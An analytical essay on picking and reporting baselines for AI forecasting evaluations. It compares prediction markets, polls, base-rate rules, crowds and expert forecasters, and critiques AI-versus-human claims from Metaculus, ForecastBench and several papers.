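The market did very well against the adjusted polls. The best mixture of the two put nearly three times as much weight on the market price as on the polls, and about five times as much before Labor Day, in early September. The polls still added some information over the whole period. The heavy weight on the price contradicts Erikson's suspicion that traders know nothing beyond the polls, at least for state contests months before the vote.

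The result against FiveThirtyEight is much less clear. Rothschild stresses that FiveThirtyEight's coefficient is never significant, and suggests that a joint forecast might be just as accurate without the polls. But over all dates the coefficients are 0.98 for Intrade and 0.85 for FiveThirtyEight, nearly an even mixture. FiveThirtyEight's coefficient narrowly misses significance at the 5% level but is significant at 10%, a standard Rothschild mentions when Intrade's misses 5% in the early period. Missing the 5% level is weak evidence that FiveThirtyEight's coefficient is zero, especially when the estimate is almost as large as Intrade's.

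The fitted mixture would also have been a poor forecasting tool in later years. In the equation with the adjusted polls, the constant a was −0.94, so if both forecasts put a race at 50%, the equation would give the incumbent party a 17% chance. That describes 2008 well, when voters turned against the Republicans, but there is no reason to expect it to hold in 2012. The test can show which forecast held information in a given set of contests, but anyone who wants to use the mixture must fit it on one set and try it on another.

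### Markets before there were polls

In 2012 Erikson and Wlezien ran a similar test over a much longer period. Other researchers had recovered presidential betting odds as far back as 1880, from traders who met on the Wall Street Curb, outside the New York Stock Exchange. London bookmakers and modern electronic exchanges supplied later prices. The combined data covered 14 elections before scientific polling began and 16 from 1936 to 2008. Nearly all the older prices dated from the eve of the election, so the study could not examine earlier stages of the campaign.

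They converted each price to the logarithm of the odds, because a winner-take-all price does not rise in a straight line with the expected vote. The log odds had a correlation of 0.96 with the vote before polling existed, but only 0.65 afterwards. The favourite lost only once before polling, in 1916. After polling began, traders on election eve favoured the wrong popular-vote winner in 1948, 1976 and 2000.

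The low figure comes largely from the early years of polling, and probably doesn't mean that polls made traders worse. In 1948 Thomas Dewey's price was 89 cents shortly before he lost to Harry Truman, because the polls were wrong and traders believed them. From 1952 on, the correlation with the vote was 0.88 for prices and 0.97 for final-week polls. Erikson and Wlezien also suggest that the betting markets shrank once people had polls to follow, which would have left fewer well-informed traders to set the price.

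In a regression predicting the vote from both final-week polls and prices, the prices added nothing useful to the polls. For 1936 to 2008 their coefficient was negative, though not significantly so. For 1952 to 2008 it was 0.11 (standard error 0.64), compared with 0.81 (standard error 0.18) for the polls. The favourite-longshot bias cannot easily explain this, because the regression could rescale the prices by any amount.

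This does not contradict the 2008 state results. Erikson and Wlezien point out that by the last week, voters have mostly made up their minds and the polls reflect this, so traders have little to add. Rothschild found that the market added information mainly in the months before that. Twelve national elections are also too few to rule out a modest contribution from the market.

### From 2022 to 2024

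Prediction markets and the claims made for them grew enormously after that, but the evidence remained mixed. In the 2022 midterm elections, FiveThirtyEight's model scored better than the exchanges Polymarket and PredictIt and the mostly play-money site Manifold, according to Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem*.

The markets had their most famous success two years later, when Donald Trump won the 2024 presidential election. Real-money markets had given him about a 60% chance, while Silver, Metaculus and Manifold had put it near 50%. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* argues that the result should change almost nobody's mind about which group was right. Suppose someone was 90% sure before the election that 50% was the correct forecast and 10% sure that the markets' 60% was. Trump's win multiplies the first figure by 0.5 and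 the second by 0.6, giving 0.45 and 0.06. Their confidence in the 50% forecast therefore falls from 90% to 0.45/0.51, or 88%.

Tangle's *Lessons from the election you could bet on* argues more broadly that markets beat the polls in seven of eight key races in 2024, and cites the old Iowa study as support. Neither result is strong evidence, because close states tend to swing together, so seven wins in one year amount to far fewer than seven independent tests, and the Iowa study's 74% came from a comparison with raw polls.

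The largest study of that year's markets, Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* (2025), examined over 2,500 political markets on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the campaign. Its main measure was the share of markets that predicted the outcome better than chance, which was 93% on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and 67% on Polymarket. These percentages cannot settle whether markets beat polls, because they compare prices with chance and not with polls or poll-based models. They are a fair way to rank the exchanges only if all of them listed equally difficult contracts.

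Their findings about prices are more useful for choosing a baseline. Identical contracts traded at different prices on different exchanges, and opportunities for risk-free profit peaked in the last two weeks, when trading should have been most efficient. An evaluator who compares a forecaster with "the market price" has to say which market, because the forecaster could beat one exchange and lose to another on the same question.

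### The midterms of November 2026

Some election results went against the prediction markets in the run-up to the 2026 midterms. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. In Wisconsin in August, a candidate priced at 95% on Kalshi lost. Fortune (2026) reported that one of Kalshi's founders answered that "5% is not 0%". That was a fair reply, since one upset proves very little about a 95% forecast.

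Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, was less careful after the midterms, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. He announced that favourites on prediction markets had won 479 of the first 487 races, or 98%, and that ordinary people had beaten the elites. Nate Silver replied that traders had sensibly followed the polls and models, and that the better models had been more confident and had reached their conclusions sooner (Boniello, 2026, *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit*). Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, also credited the markets with identifying the winners of several key races better than late polls did.

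A list of winners is close to useless for this purpose. A forecaster who gave each of those 487 favourites a 51% chance would have the same 98% record as one who gave each of them 98%. The first forecaster's Brier score would be 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for giving each a 50% chance, and the second's would be 0.016. The list also includes no other forecasts for comparison. Most American races are easy to call, and Rothschild found that on election eve in 2008 every one of the forecasts picked all the Senate winners in the sample and 49 or 50 of the 51 presidential contests. Correcting the Intrade prices made them much more accurate without changing any of the predicted winners.

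Raw polls are as poor a baseline as they were in 1988. Axios' *New Jersey governor's race* (2025) ran under a headline about markets edging out polls "again", but gives an example that undermines the headline. If 51 out of 100 voters say they will choose A, and everyone knows they will keep their word, the poll is 51–49 and the market price is close to 100%. Both are right, because the poll measures vote share and the price measures A's chance of winning.

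The New York Times made a better comparison, between market prices and election forecasts, which turn polls and other indicators into odds. Its 6 November analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that for most of the race, prediction markets "performed no better than election forecasts". The markets did better as election day approached and the polls and forecasts became stale.

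*The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026) gives more detail. The Times tracked Brier scores for individual races from 90 days before the election. Morris's own model, FiftyPlusOne, had the best record over the whole campaign, but the markets overtook it in the final days. Morris sells access to these forecasts, so it matters that another organisation scored them.

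His own figures should be read with more caution. In *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026), he reports that his forecast for control of the Senate beat Kalshi's and Polymarket's on all 95 days from 1 August. But all 95 comparisons depend on the same Senate result. The Democrats won, so the forecast that gave them the higher chance on a given day scored better that day. Morris's forecast gave them a higher chance than either market did throughout the period, which should count as one correct judgement.

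The favourite-longshot bias may account for part of that gap. On the last day, Polymarket traders gave the Democrats a 94.5% chance of winning the House and a 76% chance of winning the Senate. Morris's model gave them 98% and 79%, and Silver's gave them 96% and 82%. The 2008 formula raises Polymarket's prices to 99.6% and 88%, higher than either model's forecasts, which reverses the ranking again. This doesn't show that the markets won. The formula's multiplier of 1.64 comes from markets that were small by today's standards, and last-day prices should need less correction because the money is tied up only briefly. Still, one could object to comparing uncorrected prices with carefully calibrated models, just as people once objected to comparing uncorrected polls with market prices.

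In the final days before an election, which forecast was more accurate depended on the races and forecasters compared. McClure (2026), in *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions*, compared Polymarket with Silver's model on 415 House seats, using forecasts from the day before the vote. Polymarket scored 0.0249 and the model 0.0285. By repeatedly resampling the races at random, McClure estimated that the gap was about 1.5 standard errors, which is suggestive but not decisive. The two squared errors differed by less than 0.001 in 289 districts, so most of the gap came from the other 126. The three largest differences were all in North Carolina, which suggests that the errors were not independent and that the true uncertainty is larger than estimated.

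Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's own product with the Polymarket exchange on 16 races. It gives the superforecasters a score of 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, where lower is better, assuming the Democrat would win an undecided race in Alaska. If the Republican won there, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. About two-fifths of the first gap comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winning Democrat a 52% chance and traders gave him 43%.

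For the 2026 midterms, the hardest baseline for a new forecasting system to beat in August would have been a good poll-based model. On the day before the vote, the better choices were a market price for the House and perhaps the superforecasters for the Senate.

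## Simple rules, crowds and experts as baselines

Elections have decades of polls and often an active betting market. Most questions people ask AI forecasters have neither, so an evaluator has to choose from other baselines. The list below ranks them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Baseline | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | The forecasts contain some information |
| Historical base rate | The system can tell likelier cases from less likely ones of the same kind |
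| Last recorded value, or a standard time-series model | The system knows something that the past figures do not reveal |
| Typical individual | It forecasts better than one unaided person from a stated group |
| Median of the public | It forecasts better than many amateurs whose errors partly cancel |
| A platform's crowd forecast | It forecasts better than the pooled view of people who chose to follow the question |
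| Expert aggregate | It forecasts better than a group of proven forecasters working on the question |

The ranking of these baselines can change with the questions. For a series of monthly figures, for example, a time-series model may well beat the median public forecast.

### Rules that need no judgement

Forecasting the past frequency of Yes outcomes usually beats always saying 50%, which gets a Brier score of 0.25. If 30% of a platform's questions resolve Yes, someone who always says 30% can expect to score 0.21 without reading the questions. A system that scores 0.20 looks well ahead of chance, but always saying 30% would achieve four-fifths of its improvement over always saying 50%.

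Such a rule is well calibrated, but calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of New York City, where it rains or snows on about 121 days a year. A forecaster who gives a 33% chance every day will match the long-run frequency but won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

A base rate also has to fit the case, including how much time has already passed. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, reproduces a forecast by OpenAI's o3 model about a recall of liquid egg that began on 30 June 2024. On 17 September, o3 forecast an 80% chance that the recall would close before October. It wrote, without giving a source, that 75% of such recalls close within about 80 days and 85% within three months. But this recall had already been open for 79 days. By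 o3's figures, about 75 of every 100 similar recalls would have closed by then, and another 10 would close in the next two weeks. A recall that was still open therefore had a 10 in 25 chance, or 40%, of closing in time. The recall did close before October, so the mistake improved o3's score.

The natural baseline for a regularly recorded quantity comes from its own past values. One ForecastBench question that Karger and colleagues print asks whether the average temperature at Abbeville, in northern France, will be higher on a later date than on 21 July 2024, and one of the later dates is 17 January 2025. For that date, always saying 50% would almost certainly score 0.25, while anyone who considered the season would answer close to zero and score close to zero. The last recorded value is a poor guide here unless the rule also allows for the season.

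The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) finds no established evidence that language models extend a series of numbers more accurately than specialised models. It cites an experiment in which researchers removed the language model from several forecasting systems, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. A language model that beats people answering a short questionnaire on such questions may therefore still be less accurate than a simple statistical program, which those people had no time to run.

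### Football, baseball and film

Goel and the other researchers, all at Yahoo, wanted to know how much markets gain over simple methods. They collected over 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films. For sport, their simple model was

chance that the home team wins = b + (H − A)/2

where b is the share of games that home teams usually win, 0.58 in football. H and A are the shares of their last 16 games that the home and away teams won. If the home team won 12 of its last 16 and the visitors won 8, the formula gives 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50)/2 = 0.705, or about 71%. It ignores injuries, weather and everything else about the game. The baseball version has the same form, with b at 0.54 and a record of 162 games.

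For films, the model used the number of screens and the number of web searches for the film in the week before it opened. The base-rate rule predicted that every film would earn the average revenue of recent films, $8.1 million.

The table shows root-mean-square errors, where lower is better. For the chance of winning, the error is the square root of the Brier score, so always forecasting 50% gives 0.50. The markets are the Las Vegas betting market for sport and, for films, the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a site where people trade with play money.

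| Forecast | Market | Simple model | Base-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football: who wins | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Football: points margin | 13.3 | 13.7 | 14.5 |
| Baseball: who wins | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Films: opening revenue, log scale | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.90 |

The football model's error on the points margin was 3% larger than the market's, and the film model's was 6% larger. The average forecast from an online contest with cash prizes came within 1% of the football market. Goel and colleagues conclude that two or three numbers provide nearly all the predictive power available, and that a market's extra accuracy would rarely matter to a business or a government.

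Those percentages make the market's advantage in football look smaller than it is, because most of a 13-point error comes from luck that no forecaster can remove. The market beat the base-rate rule by 1.2 points, and the simple model beat it by 0.8, or two-thirds as much. For films, the model achieved 97% of the market's gain. In baseball, even the market barely beat a coin toss, so an AI system that matched it would have done only about as well as a one-line formula.

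Sports leagues try to keep their teams evenly matched, which could favour crude rules, so Goel and colleagues repeated the football test on the 37% of games that paired a winning team with a losing one. The base-rate rule's error rose to 15.1 points, but the simple model stayed within half a point of the markets. For films, which have no such balancing, the base-rate rule was typically off by a factor of nearly seven, compared with about two for the model and the market. Adding one or two well-chosen facts to a base rate can therefore turn a very weak baseline into a strong one.

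### Why an average beats its members

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and five people give it 50%, 60%, 75%, 80% and 95%. Their average forecast is 72%. For a true chance p and a forecast f, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The five people's expected scores are 0.25, 0.22, 0.2125, 0.22 and 0.2725. The average forecast has an expected score of 0.2104, which is lower, and therefore better, than all five because errors in opposite directions cancel.

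One of the five will come closer than the average on some questions, but over many questions the average will beat every member if their errors are independent and similar in size. If all five are equally knowledgeable and each typically misses the true chance by 20 percentage points, too high as often as too low, the squared error adds 0.2² = 0.04 to each person's score. Averaging five independent errors divides that by five, to 0.008. If the unavoidable part of the score is 0.14, each person scores 0.18 and the average scores 0.148.

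The gain from averaging shrinks when people make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5, the average scores 0.164 and half the gain is lost. Five runs of one language model on the same news articles probably share more of their errors than five people do, so averaging should help them less.

The blog Isegoria quotes the organiser of a forecasting contest with 508 entrants, who reported that the median superforecaster outscored 84% of the other participants. A simple average of all the entrants' forecasts did equally well, and the combined forecast of the 12 superforecasters reached the 97th percentile.

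A few experts do not necessarily beat a large crowd. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, found that the site's whole crowd beats small groups of its best members. But those members were unpaid volunteers, and some of their forecasts may have been out of date, whereas a large crowd supplies a steady flow of new ones. The employee warns that the result may not apply to experts hired for a specific task.

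Whether a crowd is a weaker or stronger baseline than a market can also depend on how its forecasts are pooled. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events, in which market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of people's forecasts. But team forecasts were more accurate than market prices once the researchers had given more weight to recent forecasts and better forecasters, then recalibrated the result.

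### Unfair pairings

In the example above, averaging alone improved the Brier score by 0.032. That is more than the gap behind many claims about AI forecasting, so it matters which side's forecasts are averaged. Comparing an ensemble of AI runs with a single person gives the AI this advantage.

A comparison can also be unfair to the AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced new results in October 2025, a reader objected that it had compared a single model's forecast with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. The reader suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters. Metaculus makes the second kind of comparison, between its team of bots and its team of Pros.

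Picking the best of many bots after the results are in can make a bot look better than it is. Metaculus had 173 bots in its spring 2026 tournament. Suppose each had a true score of 0.16, the same as an average human, and luck typically moved its result by 0.015 in either direction. If each bot's luck were independent, the winner would score about 0.12 and look far better than people. Real bots share models and news sources, so the effect is smaller in practice, but the evaluator should still pick the winner on one set of questions and score it on another.

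How a bot compares with the "average human" also depends on which humans are counted. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot came 37th out of 551 entrants in Metaculus's summer 2025 cup, which put it in the top 7%. Only 51 entrants had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, and among them the bot also came 37th, well below the middle. Both rankings are correct, but the first mostly compares the bot with people who skipped many of the questions.

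### The claims of 2024

Halawi and colleagues tested their system on 914 questions from five platforms, all published after their models' training data ended. The system scored 0.179 and the crowd scored 0.149. They describe the system as "approaching" human level in the paper's title, and write in the abstract that it "nears" the crowd's combined forecast and beats it "in some settings".

FutureSearch thought this the best of four papers it criticised that year, but objected to the wording of its main claim. Elsewhere in the paper, Halawi and colleagues had said that GPT-4 and Claude 2 beat an unskilled forecaster by a large margin, meaning a difference of 0.02. By that standard their system was also behind the crowd by a large margin, and FutureSearch suggested that the main claim could just as well have said so.

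The researchers had a reasonable case. The crowd usually beats individual forecasters, so they had chosen a hard opponent, and they had said so. Without their search and reasoning steps, the best model scored 0.208, and the system closed about half the gap between that score and the crowd's. Earlier systems had been much further behind. One had picked the right outcome 65% of the time, compared with the crowd's 93%, while theirs picked it 71.5% of the time on harder questions, compared with the crowd's 77%. Averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's, with four times as much weight on the crowd, also improved the crowd's score slightly, from 0.149 to 0.146.

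"Nears" is still an overstatement. Compared with always forecasting 50%, the crowd improved the score by 0.101 and the system by 0.071, so the system's improvement was 30% smaller. The gap between them varied by platform, from 0.045 on Polymarket to 0.030 on Metaculus and 0.019 on Manifold.

The claim to surpass the crowd "in some settings" is weaker still. It rests on the 22% of forecasts made early in a question's life, when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70% and the system had found at least five relevant articles. Halawi and colleagues chose these conditions on a separate set of questions, so they did not pick them to fit the test results. But the system scored 0.240 on these forecasts and the crowd 0.247, both close to the 0.25 that always saying 50% would have scored. Selecting these forecasts also required knowing the crowd's forecast.

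Another of the four papers, by Hsieh and colleagues, compared its system with forecasts from the play-money site Manifold on questions that resolved within two weeks. FutureSearch suspected that few people had traded on many of these questions, which would make the baseline weak. It also noted that the AI made its forecasts later than the humans did, when more news was available. In a third paper, from the Center for AI Safety, the AI beat the crowd only after the researchers adjusted its probabilities. FutureSearch asked whether the AI would still have won if they had adjusted the human forecasts in the same way. Supporters of election markets had raised the same objection when researchers corrected the polls but not the market prices.

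In September 2024, FutureSearch estimated AI forecasting ability against several baselines. It was fairly confident that AI systems could outperform average or even experienced forecasters, but thought it very unlikely that any came close to the crowd or to the top 2% of Metaculus users.

### A crowd and experts from different questions

A year later, Lu tested 12 newer models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. The paper reports that the best models forecast better than the crowd but still much worse than experts. On the main set of 334 questions, o3 scored 0.135 (lower is better), compared with 0.149 for the crowd and 0.0225 for a group of ten expert forecasters hired by Metaculus.

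These scores come from different question sets. The crowd's 0.149 comes from Halawi and colleagues, who used questions from five platforms and an earlier period. Lu warns that Brier scores from different question sets are not directly comparable, and claims in the abstract only that the models "ostensibly" surpass the crowd. The conclusion omits this caution. If Lu's questions were slightly easier, a model no better than the crowd could have scored 0.135 on them.

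The experts answered only 157 of the models' 334 questions. A bigger problem is that the experts' 0.0225 is a median across questions, while o3's 0.135 is a mean. The experts' mean was 0.157, worse than o3's.

Medians are misleading here because they don't reflect the size of a forecaster's worst misses. A score of 0.0225 means giving 85% to the outcome that happened, and a good forecaster may do that on half of all questions while being badly wrong on others. Someone who always claims certainty and is right 60% of the time has a perfect median score of zero but a mean score of 0.40, which is much worse than they would get by always saying 50%.

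Comparing the two means does not show that o3 beat the experts either, since Metaculus may have given the experts harder questions than the rest. On the second set of 130 questions, the experts had the better mean, 0.122 on the 41 they answered against o3's 0.138 on all 130, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Lu's figures therefore leave both comparisons open. Scoring the models on only the questions the experts answered would have been a much better test, and later comparisons of bots and Pros, such as Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, do this.

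### Time, pay and tools

A human baseline also depends on the forecasters' effort and resources. In ForecastBench's first round, members of the public received $10 for the hour-long main survey of 20 questions. Questions built from data series required a separate forecast for each of eight dates, so someone with ten of these and ten single-forecast questions would have had to give 90 forecasts, with reasons, at 40 seconds each. The superforecasters had nine days and a guaranteed $1,000, plus bonuses for accuracy. Some of their lead over the public must come from these conditions, but the published scores cannot show how much.

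Cheap forecasts can be informative. Goel and colleagues also paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, three cents per football prediction, regardless of accuracy. The average forecast of those who called themselves confident separated likely winners from unlikely ones about as well as the markets did, but it was less well calibrated, with an error of 0.10 compared with 0.02 for Las Vegas. An evaluator with results from earlier seasons could have corrected much of this error, as Erikson and Wlezien did with polls, and obtained a stronger baseline from the same people.

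Metaculus has tried to give bots and people equal conditions. In its first AI tournament, in 2024, bots had 24 hours to answer each question, according to Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*. People typically had one to three days. Both the bots and the Pros, whom Metaculus paid, had to forecast before the site revealed the crowd's view, so neither could copy it.

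Few benchmarks report such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests of AI systems that interpret images. Of these, 49 included a human baseline, and only one gave the time limit. For tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) requires developers to state at least how long people had and what resources they could use. For full credit, developers must also describe how they motivated people and how long a typical question took. The standard includes these items because people without enough time, tools or incentive produce an artificially low baseline, and the same reason applies to forecasting.

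Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger note in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters may become more accurate by using language models themselves. An evaluator can measure people with or without AI help, but people forbidden to use AI are working differently from most professionals today. Either can be a sensible baseline if the evaluator says which one it is.

### Choosing and reporting baselines

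An evaluator should choose at least three baselines before the questions resolve: the best simple rule for each type of question, a crowd forecast and an expert aggregate. Each baseline should cover the same questions as the AI system, with forecasts from the same dates. A single run of the system should be compared with a single person, and an ensemble with an aggregate of human forecasts. If developers adjust the AI's probabilities, the evaluator should also try the same adjustment on the human ones.

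An evaluator should report the strongest baseline that the system beat and the weakest one that beat the system, with both margins. For human baselines, the evaluator should also report how many people took part, who they were, how long they had, what they earned, which tools they used and how their forecasts were combined.

Halawi and colleagues could have led with the result that their system scored 0.179 on 914 questions, 0.029 better than the best language model without news and 0.030 worse than the crowd. A complete comparison would also have included a base-rate rule and a group of experts on the same questions.

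## AI systems against expert forecasters, 2024 to 2026

Metaculus has given AI systems and paid experts, called Pros, the same questions in six seasons since mid-2024. The Pro team finished ahead every time, but its lead shrank from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to about a quarter of a point in summer 2026. ForecastBench compares forecasts by current AI systems with those superforecasters made in July 2024, and the Metaculus Cup is a public tournament that both people and bots can enter.

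### How Metaculus matches bots and Pros

In the spring 2026 season of its FutureEval series, Metaculus gave the bots 327 questions between 7 January and 15 April, and each week it picked some of them at random for the Pros. Metaculus could score 99 of these shared questions, of which 63 had yes-or-no answers, 27 had numeric answers and 9 were multiple choice. One was about the average price of petrol in the United States in April, and another was about whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May.

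Ten Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had only the last hour and a half of that time. Neither side could see the other's forecasts. Metaculus scored the forecasts that stood when the question closed, so a Pro who answered on the first day and didn't update was relying on older news than the bots.

Metaculus chose the bot team by ranking all the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer and taking the top ten. A bot therefore could not get onto the team through luck on the shared questions, which both bots and Pros answered. Choosing the team from the final standings would have made the bots look better than they were. A bot from the company Cassi AI came sixth in the whole tournament and ranked above seven of the ten team members on the shared questions, but it missed the team under this rule.

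The procedure still slightly favours the bots. They qualified on questions from the same season, so nobody could have picked that team in January, whereas the Pros qualified through their records in earlier tournaments.

Metaculus combined the forecasts of each team in the same way. For a yes-or-no question it took the median. For multiple choice it took the median for each option and rescaled the results to add up to 100%, and for numbers it averaged the forecasters' probability distributions. It then compared the two teams with a head-to-head score:

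score = 100 × ln(b / p)

Here b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pro team gave to what actually happened, and ln is the natural logarithm. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Suppose the bots give an event 60% and the Pros give it 75%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or −22. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.40/0.25), or +47. The Pros lose more if they are wrong than they gain if they are right, because their forecast was more confident.

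### Six seasons of results

The table gives the bot team's average score in each season. The last column shows the probability that a bot team with that score would have given to the actual outcome if the Pros had given it 60%.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' forecast where Pros gave 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 54% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 55% |
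| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 60% |

The Pros won clearly in three of the first four seasons. For the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus put the probability that equal teams would produce so large a lead by chance at 0.00001. The bots did not improve steadily over those four seasons, and Metaculus thought their true score could have been around −15 throughout. The series has no comparison for the second half of 2025, so it cannot show when the bots caught up.

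By spring 2026 the two teams were also giving more similar forecasts on individual questions. The confidence interval narrowed from 17 points wide to 7, on almost the same number of questions (93 and 99). It would have stayed wide if the bots had reached a similar average through large wins on some questions and large losses on others.

For summer, Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would nearly always produce a gap of at least 0.26 points. The interval in the table is calculated from that p-value. The summer result is the nearest to zero, but its interval is wider than the spring interval, so it is less precise. The change from spring to summer was also well within the range of chance (p = 0.784).

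The Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, which the average does not show. In the earlier example, if the event happened two times out of three, Pros who always said 75% would win twice as often as bots who always said 60%, but the two would finish almost level on points.

The bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numerical questions, where they had scored −23.2 a year earlier. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from such small groups of questions. Bots may also have an advantage on numerical questions that is unrelated to judgement, because they submit a probability distribution through software, while people have to draw one on a screen. Some bots had put all their probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores on questions about counts,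 until Metaculus changed the format of the affected questions.

### Teams and individuals

In spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every individual bot, yet the two teams' scores were nearly equal. In summer, four Pros ranked above every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

The likely explanation is that pooling helps the bots more than the Pros. Because the Pros could read one another's forecasts and comments, each Pro's final answer already reflected some of what the other nine knew. The bots worked separately, so combining their forecasts added more new information. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

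The individual ranking also depends on Metaculus's choice to rank forecasters by total score, which penalizes missing a question. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut answered 71 of the 99 shared questions and came 15th. By average score it would have come fifth, ahead of six Pros. The claim that nine of ten Pros beat every bot is therefore true only of total scores, although the bot's average is very uncertain, with an interval from 11 to 35 points.

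The near-tie applies to the best ten bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.08, about the same as the best bots in 2024. Most of the top bots are also more than a language model with a search tool. Metaculus runs its own bots, which give different models the same short prompt, and the best of them came 18th out of 173 in spring. Metaculus' *FutureEval*, an overview of the series, estimates that good software around a model is worth about nine months of progress in the model itself. Alexander puts general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems. A person who just asks a chatbot for a probability will probably get a less accurate forecast than the bot team's.

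### The parity claim on ForecastBench

Superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in July 2024, when their median forecast was much more accurate than the best language model's. AI systems have since answered new questions. Each new round has 500 questions, half from forecasting platforms and half from data series, according to *The copier line*. The organisers keep the superforecasters on the leaderboard by estimating how their 2024 performance would carry over to the newer questions.

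Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi AI's system performed best, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system researches each question, collects forecasts from several models, and then uses another model to weigh their reasoning and produce a final forecast.

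The AI systems described as having reached "parity" were still behind the superforecasters' median in the table accompanying the institute's 16 July announcement, which *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces. The test for Cassi gave a p-value of 0.41, and those for xAI and Google DeepMind gave between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these values is low enough to show that the superforecasters were better, but they don't rule it out either.

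The results differ between the two kinds of question. By May, AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions. By July, 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions and ranks an entry after about ten days. The institute points out that these questions suit language models because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data and working out base rates.

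It gave more weight to the market questions, which often concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on these, although systems have access to an earlier market price and may partly copy it. Cassi's system was still behind overall, so it must have trailed on dataset questions. The best AI results on the two halves of the benchmark therefore came from different systems.

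The institute cautioned that its estimate for the superforecasters becomes less reliable as more time passes since the 2024 round, and that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve. It also noted that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but an entry takes 50 days to reach the main leaderboard, so scores would arrive well after the forecasts. In late November, Alexander was still linking to the July post as the evidence on ForecastBench.

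### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts to clients and is building its own AI forecasting tools, replied within weeks with *Not So Fast*. *Not So Fast* and Hatch's article for the company make several objections, some much stronger than others.

The strongest objection is that the newer models and the superforecasters never answered the same questions. Hatch quotes the institute's confirmation that the two sets do not overlap at all. The comparison therefore depends on the estimate of how difficult each set was. Only new human forecasts can fix this, because the outcomes of most of the 2024 questions are now known and may be in the training data of any new AI system asked to answer them.

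The age of the human score also matters because superforecasters may have become more accurate since 2024, especially with help from AI. De Neufville, an experienced forecaster, writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If they have improved, the 2024 score is too easy a target for the systems of 2026.

FutureEval provides a check on how much the old baseline could distort the result, because it compares bots with current human forecasters on the same questions. It also found the two nearly level. The check is imperfect because the Pros are a different group from Good Judgment's superforecasters and FutureEval's questions resolve within a few months. But if the old baseline alone explained the apparent parity, the Pros should still have been well ahead of the bots in 2026.

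Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. However, the 2024 round included a discussion stage. Good Judgment is right about the updating, but the AI systems do not update either. They submit one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, one per resolution date. The contest is therefore even in this respect, though it does not test updating, a skill that clients pay for. Allowing updates might favour AI, since rerunning a system every morning is much cheaper than reconvening a team.

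Good Judgment criticizes two market questions as dataset questions "in market clothing". One asked whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, and the other whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The complaint is fair for the temperature question, which can be forecast mostly from past readings. It is less convincing for the football question because, although a database can settle who scored more goals, a forecaster still has to judge injuries, opponents and how long each team will stay in the tournament.

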